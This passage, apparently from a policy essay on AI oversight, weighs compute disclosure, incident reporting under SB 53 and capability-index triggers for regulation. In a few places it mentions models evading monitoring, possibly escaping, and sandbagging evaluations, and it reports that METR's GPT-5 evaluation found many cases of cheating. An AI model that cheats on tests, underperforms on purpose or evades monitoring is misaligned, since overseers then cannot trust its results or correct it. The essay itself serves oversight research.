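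If the score is near 188 in late 2027, forecasters who expect a superhuman AI researcher that year should push their dates later. If it is near 203, people who expect decades of gradual change should reconsider. Neither result would show that 210 is the right number, since a model can do very well on tests and still fail at long projects. Researchers also keep replacing old tests with harder ones, so a change in pace may partly reflect the choice of tests.

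### Have the reports changed anything?

Supporters of reporting laws predict that officials will learn things they can act on. Critics expect paperwork.

No legally required report prompted the best-known government reactions of 2026. The Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 after a tip from Amazon's chief executive. Calls to strengthen SB 53 followed the Hugging Face intrusion, which California's emergency office said companies did not have to report.

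Confidential reports may have had effects that nobody outside the government can see. Public-records laws don't apply to SB 53's incident reports, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*. The emergency office sends the governor and the legislature an anonymous yearly summary, which will contain little about any single decision. The office could fix this, without naming any company, by publishing how many reports led to a follow-up question, an inspection or a proposed rule.

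A lack of results could mean either that the reports contain nothing useful or that officials have no power to respond to them. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that federal officials who learned from a report that a catastrophe was imminent would need legal authority to act quickly, and that SB 53 provides no model for that.

Reports can also do good before anyone reads them. Casper and colleagues note that financial reporting makes companies check their own books, and they expect the same from reports on computation. A fair test would therefore count both the changes companies make while preparing reports and the decisions officials make after receiving them. If several years of reports led to neither, supporters would have to concede that this kind of scrutiny removes almost none of the risk and doesn't justify even a small burden. One documented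 case in which a report helped officials prevent a theft or an escape would be strong evidence for oversight.

### How to get the missing data

Audited disclosure of how developers use their chips would help most with question 1. Larsen and Dean propose that each company record, for every computing job, the chip-hours and type of chip, who ran the job, which code and data it used, and whether its results feed into training. The company would publish the totals every two weeks. Their example shows 64% for capability research, 19% for serving customers, 4% for checking for misuse and 4% for other research, with most of the rest idle.

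Each disclosure would also describe about 30 projects that the company had labelled as not improving capabilities, chosen at random in proportion to the computing they used. If 10% of the computing under that label was capability research, the chance that the sample included at least one mislabelled project would be 1 − 0.9^30, or 96%. If only 2% was mislabelled, the chance would be 45% in any one disclosure but more than 99% over six months. An auditor would still have to recognise such a project from its description.

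Larsen and Dean acknowledge that the method is not yet strong enough for a company determined to cheat, but estimate that additional measures could keep the error to about 6%. They worry most about work on computers outside the company and about mislabelled research, which can happen without anyone deliberately lying. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would count doubtful work as capability research, because wrongly excluding a project does more damage than wrongly including one. The simplest definition would count everything a company does, but would give the company no reason to move chips to safety work.

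These disclosures show how a company divides its chips, but not how much computation went into each model. To show that, Casper and colleagues recommend an itemised report that lists every estimate the developer made and every cost it left out. An official could then recalculate the total under different rules, such as counting or excluding abandoned runs and teacher models. To protect trade secrets, developers could give the figures to an auditor who publishes only how well the figures match the models' scores.

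Answering Question 3 requires incident reporting without a spending threshold. Bommasani and colleagues recommend a system for reporting harm after a model's release, similar in purpose to those for other products, and point out that existing regulators could often act on the reports. A small company could fill in a one-page form. Reports should cover near misses, because serious accidents are rare, and should record the developer's size so that researchers can calculate rates.

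To answer question 2, evaluators would need common tests with a fixed budget for each attempt, since a model allowed 60 tries will look better than one allowed a single try. An outside body should run at least some of the tests, because developers may publish only their best results. Epoch AI runs its own tests for this reason, but its general index requires results from at least four tests, so lesser-known models often have no score.

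### Capability triggers in practice

A capability trigger seems to avoid most of these problems, because a regulator who can measure danger directly doesn't need to know what the model cost. Besides loss, Kaplan suggests tracking a model's general ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) likewise gives AI's share of development work and the quality of monitoring at least as much weight as the usual scores.

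On LessWrong, ptd proposes requiring companies to devote 25% of their computing to safety by the time a model reaches 205 on Epoch's index. ptd starts from a 2026 hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, which did $3 billion to $6 billion of damage when the best public model scored 169. If every 5 points double the danger, a model scoring 205 is about 150 times as dangerous as one scoring 169, and a $5 billion loss becomes one of about $700 billion, on the scale of the Chernobyl disaster. ptd admits that the doubling assumption is inaccurate, and nobody has measured how damage rises with the score.

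Even with a better number, the index would make an awkward legal trigger. Epoch AI recalculates it as results come in, so a model's score can shift slightly when nobody has changed or retested the model. A company whose model scored just under 205 could cross the line because a rival released a new model. A model could also become very good at one dangerous task while its general score stayed below the line.

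A bigger problem is that a developer learns a model's final score only after training it, when a thief could already have copied the model or it could have escaped. Loss helps forecast early how strong a model will be after pretraining, but it misses what reinforcement learning adds later. Kaplan also warns that a company could make its loss look worse without weakening the model, at almost no cost. Testing at intervals during training would shorten the delay, but someone would first have to decide which runs to test.

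Tests can also understate what a model can do. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, it used another AI to review the model's reasoning for signs of deliberate underperformance. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) concluded that deliberate underperformance was unlikely, but reported many cases of cheating. METR also relied on OpenAI's answers to a checklist about whether the results might be misleading. The check was useful, but it required readable reasoning and a cooperative company, and METR expected to need much more work as models became more capable. Users may find abilities that the testers missed, as happened with Fable 5.

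Researchers could use past models to compare spending rules with standard tests as triggers for oversight. For every model that turned out to be dangerous, they would record when a spending rule would first have applied, when a standard test would have revealed the danger, and when somebody actually discovered it. The spending rule should nearly always come first for models that were expensive to train, because it can apply before training begins. The comparison would be most informative for cheap models, where a spending rule may never apply and even a late test could be officials' only warning.
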